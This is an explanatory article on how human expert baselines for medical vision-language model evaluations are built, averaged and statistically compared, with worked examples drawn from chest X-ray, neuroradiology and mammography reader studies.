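# Expert human baselines for vision-language models on clinical image tasks: how clinicians differ and how their scores are averaged

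## What a human baseline is and the choices behind it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. For example, a doctor can give it a chest X-ray and ask whether a lung has collapsed. Researchers who test VLMs on medical images usually give the same cases to clinicians, because a model's score of 74% is hard to interpret without knowing how a doctor would score. These clinicians are called readers, and their score, or set of scores, is the human baseline. Claims that a model matches experts or falls short of them depend on this baseline.

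In an invented example, three clinicians answer the same 100 questions and get 60, 70 and 86 right, while a model gets 74. The model scores higher than the clinicians' average of 72 and higher than two of the three clinicians, but 12 points lower than the best one. A paper could truthfully report any of these results in its abstract. The average also depends on which clinicians are included. Without the strongest it drops to 65, and without the weakest it rises to 78, which is above the model's score.

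Real data can show a similar pattern. *Artificial intelligence for the detection and classification of occupational pneumoconioses*, a review of AI for lung diseases caused by dust, describes a test that compared a model called MLANet with three qualified radiologists. The model reached 95.40% accuracy, and the radiologists reached 86.21%, 93.10% and 96.55%. The radiologists averaged 91.95%, so the model again beat the average and two of the three readers. All four individual scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 87. If the test had 87 cases, the best radiologist got one more right than the model.

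### How researchers build a baseline

Building a human baseline starts with choosing cases, including how difficult they should be. In *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation*, Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues (2025) used 100 brain and spine cases from Radiopaedia, a free online teaching collection. One neuroradiologist picked the cases at their own discretion, aiming for the mix of diseases seen in routine practice. Of these, 65 were straightforward, 25 intermediate and 10 challenging. Five neuroradiologists averaged 86.2% accuracy, and the best of five VLMs reached 35%. With 65 challenging cases instead of 10, the neuroradiologists' average would presumably have been lower.

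Researchers also decide how many of the cases are abnormal. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, a study of tubes and lines on chest X-rays, drew 377 films for its readers from a pool of 4,813 and deliberately included all 10 with a badly placed breathing tube. Without this enrichment, the sample would have had too few bad placements for a comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts enrichment, but its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, warns that readers may change how they read if they notice the unusual number of sick patients.

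Another choice is the reference standard, meaning the answers that count as correct and the method that produced them. A biopsy or a later examination can settle some cases, but the standard is often another expert's opinion of the same image. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for detecting inflammation around tooth roots, found that 33 of 44 studies used an expert reading of the same images the model received. Only six checked the lesion against independent evidence from the same period, such as a 3D scan or tissue under a microscope. A score against an expert reading measures agreement with that expert, so a reader who correctly spots a lesion the expert missed is marked wrong.

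This is also why someone who helped write the answer key cannot serve as an independent baseline. A reader who wrote the key alone would score 100% by construction, and sharing the work reduces this advantage without removing it. Suppose three doctors each get 80% of yes/no cases right, make their mistakes independently, and set the key by majority vote. Each doctor disagrees with the key only when both colleagues vote the other way, which happens in 16% of cases, so each scores 84%. A fourth doctor of the same skill scores 73.8%, because the key is wrong in about one case in ten and the fourth doctor had no vote in it. A model of the same skill would also score 73.8%, and would look ten points worse than the "experts" despite being just as good. Under the FDA guidance, the clinicians who set the truth should therefore not take part in the performance test.

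The choice of readers also affects the baseline score. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, consultant radiologists working without AI read 82.3% of mammograms correctly, while senior and junior residents (doctors still training as radiologists) scored 76.1% and 75.8%. A model that scored 79% would do better than the residents but worse than the consultants. The word "clinicians" can also cover unusual groups. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, compared their top model with three medical students and one attending physician. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* used five radiologists who had just passed the 2025 edition of that exam, so the baseline could not be lowered by anyone who had failed it.

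A human baseline also depends on which images the readers see. In a hospital, a radiologist scrolls through a whole scan, but Meddeb and colleagues gave their readers between one and four JPG images per case. This probably made the task harder in one way and easier in another. The readers lost the other slices, but a colleague had already found the ones that clearly showed the disease, and the paper concedes that picking them is part of making the diagnosis. Loss of detail should matter most when the finding is small. In *How does image quality affect radiologists' perceived ability for image interpretation*, fifteen breast-screening radiologists judged for themselves how much degradation they could accept, and they tolerated less blur when looking for calcifications (small calcium deposits) than for soft-tissue lesions. The study did not score their diagnoses.

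Clinical history usually helps readers. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 studies in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*. In one, seven readers looked at 50 X-rays of injured limbs twice, first with a bare description such as "injured hand" and then with the exact site of the symptoms. Correct readings rose from 253 of 350 (72.3%) to 281 (80.3%). Another study, with five readers and 247 chest X-rays, found no significant difference. The benefit may depend on the reader's experience. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* reports that experienced readers gained less from the information than residents did, but it tested only one resident.

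The instructions given to clinicians can matter more than any of these choices. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) used 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a weekly multiple-choice quiz on the website of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Nine physicians each answered the questions in their own specialty. They got 77.8% right from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, got 81.6%, so whether it beat the physicians depends on which of their scores is used. There is a decent case for either. The model had no web access, which supports testing physicians from memory, but doctors do have web access at work.

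Time limits have a similar effect, although the clearest evidence comes from lay people looking at everyday pictures. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and 153 people on questions about images. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question were right 66.9% of the time, and 13 models scored higher. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81.0% of the time, and only 6 models scored higher. No clinical deadline is as short as 80 milliseconds, so the size of the effect will not carry over to a radiologist with two minutes per case, though the direction probably will.

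The last choice is how to score the answers, which depends on their format. A reader who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will average 80% with two options per question, 68% with five, and about 60% in free text, where lucky guesses are rare. Kang and colleagues found that human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when they replaced two-option questions with the original sets of up to five options. Model accuracy fell by 18 to 26 points, so the format can change the gap between humans and models as well as their scores.

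When answers are free text, someone has to decide what counts as the same diagnosis. Meddeb and colleagues accepted "acute ischemic stroke" where the key named a stroke in a particular artery, but rejected different diagnoses that look similar on the scan. An OpenAI model scored the answers first, and two co-authors who knew which answers came from humans checked the scores. The paper says that the neuroradiologist who chose the cases took no part in the scoring, but later lists the neuroradiologist's initials among those who verified the scores.

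### Turning several readers into one number

The reader average is the mean of the individual scores, which is also the expected score of a single reader picked at random from the group. Recomputing it with each reader left out in turn shows how much it depends on any one person. In the invented example, these leave-one-out averages are 78, 73 and 65, and the model's score of 74 is higher than two of them.

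A best-reader baseline is the score of the highest-scoring individual, so a model beats it only by outscoring everyone who took the test. This baseline tends to rise with the size of the group, because adding a reader can raise the maximum but never lower it. The top score also partly reflects luck, so whoever comes top on 100 cases would probably do a little worse on the next 100.

The majority answer is the answer that most readers gave to a case, scored as if it came from one reader. Its score shows how well the group could do by voting, and it can be far from the average reader's score. *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* (Kaczmarczyk, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024) used 945 cases from the same NEJM quiz, with more than 85 million votes from visitors to the site. On average, 49.4% of the votes on a case were correct, but the most popular answer was correct in 90.8% of cases.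 The best model at the time, Claude 3 Haiku, scored 59.8%, which is 10 points above the average participant and 31 points below the majority answer.

The gap arises because an answer can win a vote without a majority. With five options, the right one wins with 30% of the votes if the wrong ones split the rest evenly. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, merged independent lists of diagnoses and found that groups of as few as two physicians beat individuals, and that groups of nonspecialists beat single specialists in the specialists' own field.

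Individual scores alone are not enough to calculate how accurate a majority vote would be. In the earlier example, three clinicians scored 60, 70 and 86 on 100 questions. If all the questions are yes/no and no two clinicians err on the same one, the majority is right every time. If their errors coincide in pairs as often as those scores permit, the majority is right on only 58 questions, fewer than the weakest clinician. Readers can therefore know the majority's score only if a study publishes each clinician's answer to every question or computes the vote itself.

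Finally, the share of readers beaten is the proportion of individuals who scored below the model, which is two thirds in the example. It shows where the model would rank among these readers but not by how much it beat them, so beating someone by one case counts the same as beating them by thirty. With three readers, the share can only change in steps of a third, so very fine percentages require a large or simulated panel. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-4, working from text alone, outperformed 99.98% of simulated human readers on 38 cases.

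### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

So far a score has meant the share of correct answers. When the question is whether a disease is present, that number doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake. Here are invented counts for one reader and 100 patients.

| | Diseased (reference standard) | Healthy (reference standard) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader says diseased | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Reader says healthy | 4 | 72 | 76 |
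| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a reader classifies 100 cases, 20 diseased and 80 healthy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases the reader calls diseased (16 of 20, or 80%). Specificity is the share of healthy cases the reader calls healthy (72 of 80, or 90%). Accuracy is the share of all cases the reader classifies correctly (88 of 100, or 88%). A reader who called every case healthy would have 80% accuracy, with 100% specificity and zero sensitivity. Calling cases diseased more readily tends to raise sensitivity and lower specificity, and an ROC curve plots this trade-off.

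Accuracy depends on the share of test cases that are cancers. On the Singapore mammograms, consultants had a sensitivity of 68.5% and senior residents 55.4%, while their specificities were close, at 96% and 96.7%. Each group's published accuracy is almost exactly midway between its sensitivity and specificity, which implies that about half the test cases were cancers. If the same sensitivities and specificities held in a screening population with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the senior residents would have higher accuracy than the consultants, 96.5% against 95.9%, even though they would miss more cancers.

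Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Put a second reader in place of the reference standard in the table, and the two agree on 88 cases of 100. But one says "diseased" 24% of the time and the other 20%, so even if they answered at random at those rates they would agree on 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 65.6% of cases. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that it could have been:

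κ = (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

Two readers can agree on most images and still have a low kappa. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), two readers agreed on 81% of the original X-rays, for a kappa of 0.620. When a mask covered a corner of the films, agreement rose to 85% but kappa fell to 0.265. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 50% for the original films and 80% for the masked ones. For chance agreement to reach 80%, both readers must have favored the same answer, each giving it for roughly four in five or more of the masked films, so they would often agree whatever the image showed.

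Kappa is also a rough indication of how much a baseline would change with different people. Jin and colleagues used one physician per question in their main results, so there was no second score to average. They also recruited a second physician for the 34 internal-medicine questions but left that physician's answers out of the main results. Kappa between the two physicians' closed-book answers was 0.523.

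## How much radiologists differ: 227 readers of the same chest X-rays

A study with one or two physicians per question cannot show how much its human baseline would change with different physicians. That requires a large panel, and *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest. Its dataset, Collab-CXR, contains the judgments of 227 radiologists on chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI in the experiment, CheXpert, is an image classifier rather than a VLM and gives a probability for each of 14 findings, but the radiologists' judgments are still useful for any baseline.

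### The experiment

The radiologists worked remotely under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, or all three. They used a slider to give the probability of each finding on a list of 104. For findings they didn't rule out, they also said whether they would treat or follow up.

Nobody read all 324 films. The researchers ran three designs, and the number of readings per person varied a lot between them.

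| Design | Radiologists | Different cases each | Readings each | Readings each without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no case repeated | 159 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 2: every case in all four conditions | 33 | 60 | 240 | 120 |
| 3: every case without AI, then with it | 35 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

In Design 2, radiologists waited at least two weeks before seeing the same X-ray again. In the first two designs, half of the unaided readings came with the clinical history and half without, so there are few readings per radiologist in any one condition. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the Design 1 data, has 2,385 readings of the X-ray alone, or 15 per radiologist.

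The participants came from teleradiology companies that serve US hospitals and from VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. Their level of experience is unclear. Moehring and colleagues give an average of 22 years, while *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) gives a median of 6 years for the 136 with survey answers.

The participants seem to have been about as good as radiologists in ordinary practice. In the main analysis of the data, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared them with the Stanford radiologists who had first read the films. On two broad findings, each group disagreed with the reference standard 19.4% of the time. Low effort probably doesn't explain the participants' errors, because offering a random subset of them a bonus for accuracy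 made no significant difference.

### The reference standard and the AI's rank

Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers built the reference standard from expert opinion. Five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years of experience, read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average probability the five assigned to it was above 50%. For about 30% of judgments on the two broad findings, that average was statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

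Agarwal and colleagues scored each radiologist by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists.

This rank depends heavily on the answer key. The researchers also built a second key from the participants' readings, excluding each radiologist's answers when scoring that radiologist. The AI beat only 43% of the radiologists against this key, or 48% when the key came from readings without clinical history. When Agarwal and colleagues kept the Mount Sinai key but dropped the uncertain cases, the AI beat 61%. The AI and the participants were the same each time, so the claim that this AI outperforms most radiologists holds under the Mount Sinai key but not under the one built from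 participants' readings.

One likely reason is that the two groups had different thresholds for calling a patient abnormal. The Mount Sinai radiologists called 19% of the patients abnormal, while the participants called 51% abnormal. Someone who shares the participants' threshold will score lower against the Mount Sinai key than against the participants' key, with no change in skill.

The AI's rank also varies by finding. Under the Mount Sinai key, it beat 89% of radiologists at spotting atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) but only 42% at spotting edema (fluid in the lungs). Agreement between radiologists also differs between findings. For the 22,712 chest X-rays in *CheXthought* (2026) that at least two readers interpreted, kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and 0.44 for lung opacity. *CheXthought* attributes disagreement more to vague definitions than to rare diseases.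 One of the two broad findings in Agarwal and colleagues' main analysis is airspace opacity, a similarly vague label, so their radiologists may appear to disagree more than they would on pneumothorax alone.

### Separating skill from luck

Yu and colleagues analyzed 140 of the radiologists, those from Design 2 and most of those from Design 1, on 15 findings. Without AI, their sensitivities ranged from 20.0% to 92.7%, with the middle half spanning 15.3 percentage points. Their specificities ranged from 81.5% to 99.2%, with the middle half spanning 4.0 points. Part of the spread in sensitivity must come from how readily each radiologist reports a finding, which is separate from skill.

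Luck explains another part of the spread. Most of these radiologists read 30 cases without AI. Based on the published prevalences, 30 cases contain about 28 positive labels across the 15 findings. If every radiologist had a true sensitivity of 60% and the labels were independent, their measured sensitivities would still have a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the middle half would span about 12 points, compared with the 15.3 observed. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the raw range greatly exaggerates how much radiologists differ. Labels on the same film are related, which would make luck matter even more.

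Scores for single findings are noisier still. Agarwal and colleagues calculated them from readings with clinical history and no AI, and each radiologist in Design 1 read 15 films that way. Each of the two broad findings was present in about 15% of cases, so a typical radiologist saw about two positive films for each. Even with both findings pooled, three radiologists had an AUC below 0.5, which would mean they did worse than guessing. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to small samples.

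The researchers deal with luck in two ways. The first is empirical Bayes shrinkage, which pulls each score toward the group average, and pulls harder when scores are noisier. In its simplest form:

estimate = group average + B × (raw score − group average)

B = variance of true ability / (variance of true ability + variance from luck)

For example, suppose raw scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 8. The variance of true ability is then 100 − 64 = 36, so its standard deviation is 6 points and B is 36/100 = 0.36. If a radiologist scored 20 points above the average, their estimated ability is 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 points above the average.

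Shrinkage gives a better estimate of each reader's ability, but the shrunken scores vary less than true abilities do. In this example, their standard deviation is 3.6, compared with 6 for true abilities. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model 3 points above the average beats 80% of the shrunken scores, 69% of the true abilities and 62% of the raw scores. Agarwal and colleagues' figure of 78% uses shrunken scores, so it may be somewhat high.

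In the second method, split sampling, Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's unaided error on one set of cases and their error with AI help on a different set. Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the reference standard's, on a scale of 0 to 100. Luck on the first set can't carry over to the second, so any link between the two errors reflects a lasting difference between radiologists.

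Radiologists' unaided errors were strongly linked to their errors on the other cases. Those with the lowest unaided errors averaged 8.0 points of error on these cases, and those with the highest averaged 14.9. For airspace opacity alone, the figures were 15.6 and 41.1. The gap would probably be at least as wide without AI, since seeing the same AI prediction tends to make radiologists' answers more similar. Agarwal and colleagues found that adding the clinical history reduced the average error on their two broad findings by only 0.9 points, from 22.6. Error can therefore depend far more on which radiologist reads the X-ray than on whether that radiologist sees the history.

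When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure radiologists' unaided performance and their gain from AI, weaker radiologists appeared to gain more. The effect was no longer significant with split sampling, which uses separate cases for each measurement. Many of the radiologists who seemed weak had been unlucky on their unaided cases and did better the next time.

You could not always pick out the strong readers by job title. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 films without AI, and the junior doctors averaged 593 points while the senior ones averaged 599. Seniority made more of a difference in the Singapore mammography study.

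### Why more cases cannot replace more readers

Real differences between radiologists limit how precise a human baseline can be. Suppose R readers all read the same C cases, and a researcher wants to know how much the reader average would vary if the study were repeated with new readers and new cases. The variance of the average is

reader variance / R + case variance / C + reader-by-case variance / (R × C)

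Reader variance is the spread in true ability among the readers a study could have recruited. Case variance arises because some cases are harder than others for everyone. Reader-by-case variance covers the rest, which includes differences in which cases each reader finds hard, as well as readers' inconsistency.

The number of cases, C, does not appear in the first term, so adding cases does not reduce it. A study with three readers and a million cases would measure those three readers' performance almost perfectly but provide little information about radiologists in general.

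For example, the reader variance could be 36 (a standard deviation of 6 points), the case variance 600 and the reader-by-case variance 1,200. These values are invented, but they add up to the total variance that right-or-wrong answers would have at an accuracy of about 76%.

| Readers | Cases | Reader term | Case term | Reader-by-case term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4.7 |
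| 3 | 400 | 12 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 100 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.18 | 6 | 0.06 | 2.5 |

Three readers with 400 cases each and twelve readers with 100 cases each both require 1,200 readings, but the twelve readers give a more precise average. Their average is even more precise than that of three readers with 10,000 cases each. With 200 readers, as in the last row, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the cases, so recruiting more readers would barely help.

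Collab-CXR seems to resemble the case in the last row. Its readers saw different subsets of the films, so the formula does not apply exactly, but Agarwal and colleagues account for both sources of uncertainty by clustering standard errors by radiologist and by patient. The radiologists' average error with the X-ray alone is 22.6 points, with a standard error of 1.0. Adjusting for differences between findings and between radiologists lowers the standard error only to 0.9, while also adjusting for differences between patients lowers it to 0.2.

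### Three readers and an interval of ±15

Most studies of VLMs have far fewer than 200 readers. If three radiologists score 69, 75 and 81, their average is 75 and their standard deviation is 6, so the standard error of the average is 6/√3, or about 3.5 points.

The 95% interval is 75 ± 15, or 60 to 90. The standard deviation is estimated from only three scores, which leaves two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for the standard error is 4.3. The common rule of thumb of doubling the standard error would give about ±7, but it assumes that the standard deviation is known.

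The multiplier is so large because three scores give a very imprecise estimate of the spread. If abilities follow a bell curve, an observed standard deviation of 6 is consistent with a true one anywhere from about 3 to 38. Radiologists in general might be about equally skilled, or they might vary widely and these three happened to be similar.

A model that scored 85 on this test would beat all three radiologists. But 85 is inside the interval, so the data don't rule out an average of 85 or more in the wider population of radiologists. The interval also reflects only the uncertainty from sampling readers, not from sampling test cases.

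A standard deviation of 6 points is realistic. In *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022), the radiologists' AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.85, averaging 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Chance accounts for some of this spread too. *Docs are ROCs* (2020), a paper on summarizing groups of readers, notes that the number of readers contributes strongly to the uncertainty when there are fewer than ten.

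### Multi-reader multi-case analysis

The standard method in radiology for analyzing readers and cases together is multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis. Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published one of the most widely used versions in 1995, and Stephen Hillis and others later improved it. In a typical MRMC study, every reader reads every case under two conditions. For example, in *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model*, 32 radiologists each read 2,848 brain scans without AI and, after a break, again with it.

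The Obuchowski-Rockette method starts with one score per reader per condition, such as an AUC. It treats both the readers and the cases as random samples from larger populations. The spread of the scores shows how much the readers differ. To see how much the cases matter, the analyst can drop one case at a time and recalculate every reader's scores. If the scores tend to rise and fall together, the readers share some error from the choice of cases, and adding readers will not reduce it. The method gives an average score for each condition, with a confidence interval and a p-value for the difference. These results apply to new readers and cases similar to those in the study.

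A comparison between one model and a group of readers needs a small change. The readers stand in for other radiologists, but the model does not stand in for other models, because the question is about this particular one. The analyst therefore treats the model as fixed and calculates the difference between its score and each reader's score on the same cases. The standard error of the average difference is

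√(S²/R + K)

Here S² is the variance of the R differences, and K is the covariance between two readers' differences that comes from their reading the same cases. K shrinks as the number of cases grows, and it tends to be smaller when the model and the readers do poorly on the same cases. S² doesn't shrink in the same way. The model's score is the same in every difference, so S² is the variance of the readers' scores. Running the model a hundred times would make its score steadier but would not make up for having only three readers.

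MRMC analysis can run with two readers, since two scores are enough to calculate a variance, but the results are of little use. If readers' scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, and counting only the uncertainty about readers, the 95% interval is ±54 points with two readers, ±15 with three, ±7 with five and ±4 with ten. Three readers can therefore be enough to detect a very large gap, such as the neuroradiologists' 51-point lead in Meddeb and colleagues' study, but not a gap of five points.

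A study with very few readers can instead treat them as fixed and let only the cases vary. This usually makes the interval much narrower, but the conclusion then covers only those readers. There may be good evidence that a model outscored the three radiologists in a study, but not that it outscores radiologists in general. Larger panels make the broader claim possible. In LUNA25's *Reader Study*, for instance, 75 readers assessed 300 chest CT cases for the risk that a lung nodule is cancerous.

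### Choosing one representative reader

Some researchers pick one typical reader instead of averaging. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, using a Dutch study in which 12 breast radiologists each read the same 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The paper cites possible drawbacks of averaging and uses the radiologist with the sixth-highest AUC, 0.934.

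This suited Mastrianni and colleagues, who wanted to model what happens when an AI clears or flags some patients before a radiologist looks at the images. They needed a complete ROC curve and a measure of how closely the radiologist's scores tracked the AI's on the same patients. One person's scores provide both, but the average of 12 people's scores may not resemble any one person's.

The middle score is also less affected by extreme scores than the average is. If the strongest of the three radiologists above had scored 95 instead of 81, the average would have risen from 75 to almost 80, but the middle score would have stayed at 75.

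The drawback is that the comparison then uses only 150 of the 1,800 readings. For 12 readers whose abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 points, the sixth-best score varies by about 2.2 points from one panel to the next, compared with 1.7 for the average. It is also about 0.6 points too high, because the median of 12 scores lies halfway between the sixth and the seventh. Luck also affects who comes sixth, so a different set of 150 mammograms could easily have produced a different "typical" radiologist.

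## A model compared with the best of three residents: ReXVQA

Researchers can compare a model with the best reader in a group rather than a typical one. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight VLMs and three radiology residents on questions about chest X-rays. The top model, Google's MedGemma, scored 83.84%, and the best resident scored 77.27%. *ReXVQA* calls this a milestone at which AI exceeds expert performance.

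### The questions and the scores

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 695,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the radiologists' reports into bullet points, then turned those into questions with four options. The researchers gave it only the text so that it wouldn't misread the images. About 37% of the questions ask which finding is absent, 36% ask which is present, and 21% ask for a likely diagnosis. Most of the rest ask where a finding is, and 0.4% involve measurements.

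The residents answered questions on 200 randomly sampled cases. The paper gives these scores for them and for six of the models:

| | Score (%) | Correct answers out of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 83.84 | 166 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 77.78 | 154 |
| Reader 3 | 77.27 | 153 |
| Reader 2 | 69.70 | 138 |
| Janus | 66.16 | 131 |
| Reader 1 | 65.66 | 130 |
| Eagle2 | 64.14 | 127 |
| Phi-3.5 | 37.88 | 75 |
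| LLaVA | 24.75 | 49 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. With 200 questions, every score would be a multiple of 0.5, but none is. All nine match whole numbers out of 198, the only total up to 200 that fits. The paper doesn't explain the missing two questions, but it mentions a reader study of 300 questions in which two were found to be faulty, so the researchers may have removed those.

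### Against the average and against the best

The residents averaged 70.9%. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, beat that average by 7 points but beat Reader 3, the best resident, by only one question. An abstract could therefore describe this result as a clear win over residents or as a tie with the best of them. The average also depends heavily on Reader 3. It falls to 67.7% without that resident and rises to 73.5% without Reader 1. Janus, a model from DeepSeek, got one more question right than Reader 1 but scored almost 5 points below the residents' average.

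Qwen2.5-VL's score is also a problem, because the model got 65.55% on ReXVQA's full private test of 41,007 questions, 12 points lower than on the residents' questions.

About one point of this gap comes from how the paper averages scores. The 65.55% is the plain mean of the model's scores on the five types of question, so 179 questions about measurements count as much as 15,408 about absent findings. If every question counts equally, Qwen2.5-VL gets 66.6%. The paper uses this mean of five scores for every model except MedGemma, whose 83.24% is an average over all questions. If every model is scored as MedGemma was, Gemini 1.5 Pro becomes the runner-up, rising from 63.3% to 70.8%, and Janus, the previous runner-up, drops to 65.7%.

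The remaining 11 points are more than three standard errors for a sample of 198, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, instead did worse on the residents' questions, scoring 37.9% compared with 58.0% on the full test. A different mix of question types can't explain both gaps. Qwen2.5-VL does well only on absent findings, which would have to make up at least two thirds of the sample for it to reach 78%. But Phi-3.5 is also good at those questions, so with that mix it would have scored at least 60%. The models may have received different prompts or images in the reader study.

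If Qwen2.5-VL had scored 66.6% on the residents' questions, it would have been roughly level with the weakest resident instead of the strongest. MedGemma's scores on the two sets are almost identical, so this problem doesn't affect the paper's main claim.

### Is a lead of 13 questions significant?

MedGemma got 13 more questions right than Reader 3. Because both answered the same questions, the natural way to check whether this could be luck is McNemar's test. It ignores the questions that both got right and those that both got wrong, since these can't separate the two. Of the remaining questions, let b be the number that only the model got right and c the number that only the resident got right. If the two are equally good, b and c should be about the same. The test statistic is

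χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this is above 3.84.

Here b − c is 13, so the statistic is 169 / (b + c), which is above 3.84 only if b + c is less than 44. The lead would be significant if MedGemma won 28 of these questions and lost 15, for example, but not if it won 38 and lost 25. An exact version of the test, which is safer with such small numbers, requires b + c to be 37 or less.

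Pal and colleagues don't report b + c. Reader 3 missed 45 questions and MedGemma missed 32, so b + c could be anywhere from 13, if Reader 3 missed everything that MedGemma missed, to 77, if they had no mistakes in common. If their mistakes were independent, it would be about 62, giving a p-value of about 0.10. Some questions are harder for everyone, so the true number is probably lower than 62, but it's unclear whether it is below 44.

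The paper reports that kappa between models and readers was typically 0.3 to 0.5, but not whether this measures agreement on the option chosen or only on whether the answer was right. If it measures agreement on whether the answer was right, a kappa in that range would put b + c between about 31 and 44, and the lead would be significant by the standard test. If it measures agreement on the option chosen, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that MedGemma and Reader 3 chose the same option on only about 124 questions. b + c would then be at least 71, and the lead would not be significant. Publishing each answer, or just b and c, would show whether the lead is significant.

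The other two residents are a simpler case. MedGemma's leads of 28 and 36 questions over them are significant however the mistakes overlap.

### These residents and residents in general

McNemar's test treats the resident as fixed, so even a significant result would apply only to Reader 3. A claim about residents in general has to account for the chance that a different three would have scored differently. The three residents' scores have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, which gives a standard error of 3.4 for their average. The 95% interval for that average, using the multiplier of 4.3 for three readers, runs from 56.2% to 85.5%.

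MedGemma's 83.84% is just inside this interval, so the residents' scores don't quite rule out, at the 5% level, that residents like these would match MedGemma on average. The p-value is 0.06 even before allowing for uncertainty from the choice of questions.

This is mostly because there were only three readers. If six residents had produced the same average and standard deviation, the interval would be 65% to 77%, and MedGemma's score would be well above it. Adding questions would have narrowed the interval much less, because it doesn't reduce the reader term in the variance formula.

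### Why the best reader is an unstable yardstick

The expected top score rises with the number of people who take the test. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three will on average score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten 1.54. The table below assumes that residents average 71% with a standard deviation of 6 points, which is close to what the three residents scored.

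| Residents tested | Expected top score, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected top score (%) | MedGemma's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 76 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 80 | 4 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 83 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 86 | −2 |

The model and the population of residents are the same in every row. MedGemma comfortably beats the best of three residents, but it would probably lose to at least one of 100. So "better than the best resident" means little without the number of residents, and two papers that make this comparison with different numbers of readers are not directly comparable. The expected average is the same for any group size, and a larger group only makes the estimate of it more precise.

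The top score is also partly luck, because the same questions are used both to pick the best reader and to measure that reader's ability. Even if three residents had the same true ability of 71%, the best of them would be expected to score almost 74% on 198 questions. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 3 points, so it could account for roughly 30% of the variance between these three residents. Moving Reader 3's score 30% of the way toward the average gives an estimated ability of about 75%, which is 2 points below the published score, so the comparison with the best reader puts the model at a slight disadvantage.

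Like the best resident, MedGemma had the top score in its group, which was eight models tested on the same questions. But its score of 83.24% on the full test suggests that luck helped it very little.

### The case for using the best reader

Despite these problems, beating the best reader is harder than beating the average, because it means beating everyone in the group. A model that scored 72% would be above the average of these three residents but 5 points below Reader 3. Comparing the model with the top score shows directly whether any of the residents did better.

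Comparing a model with the best reader also keeps a weak recruit from making the model look better. If a fourth resident had been tired or careless and scored 50%, the average would have dropped from 70.9% to 65.7%, enough to put Janus above it, but the top score would still have been 77.27%.

That protection works only if at least one reader in the group is good. The researchers can still make the test easier for the model by recruiting fewer readers or readers with less training.

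### From residents to experts

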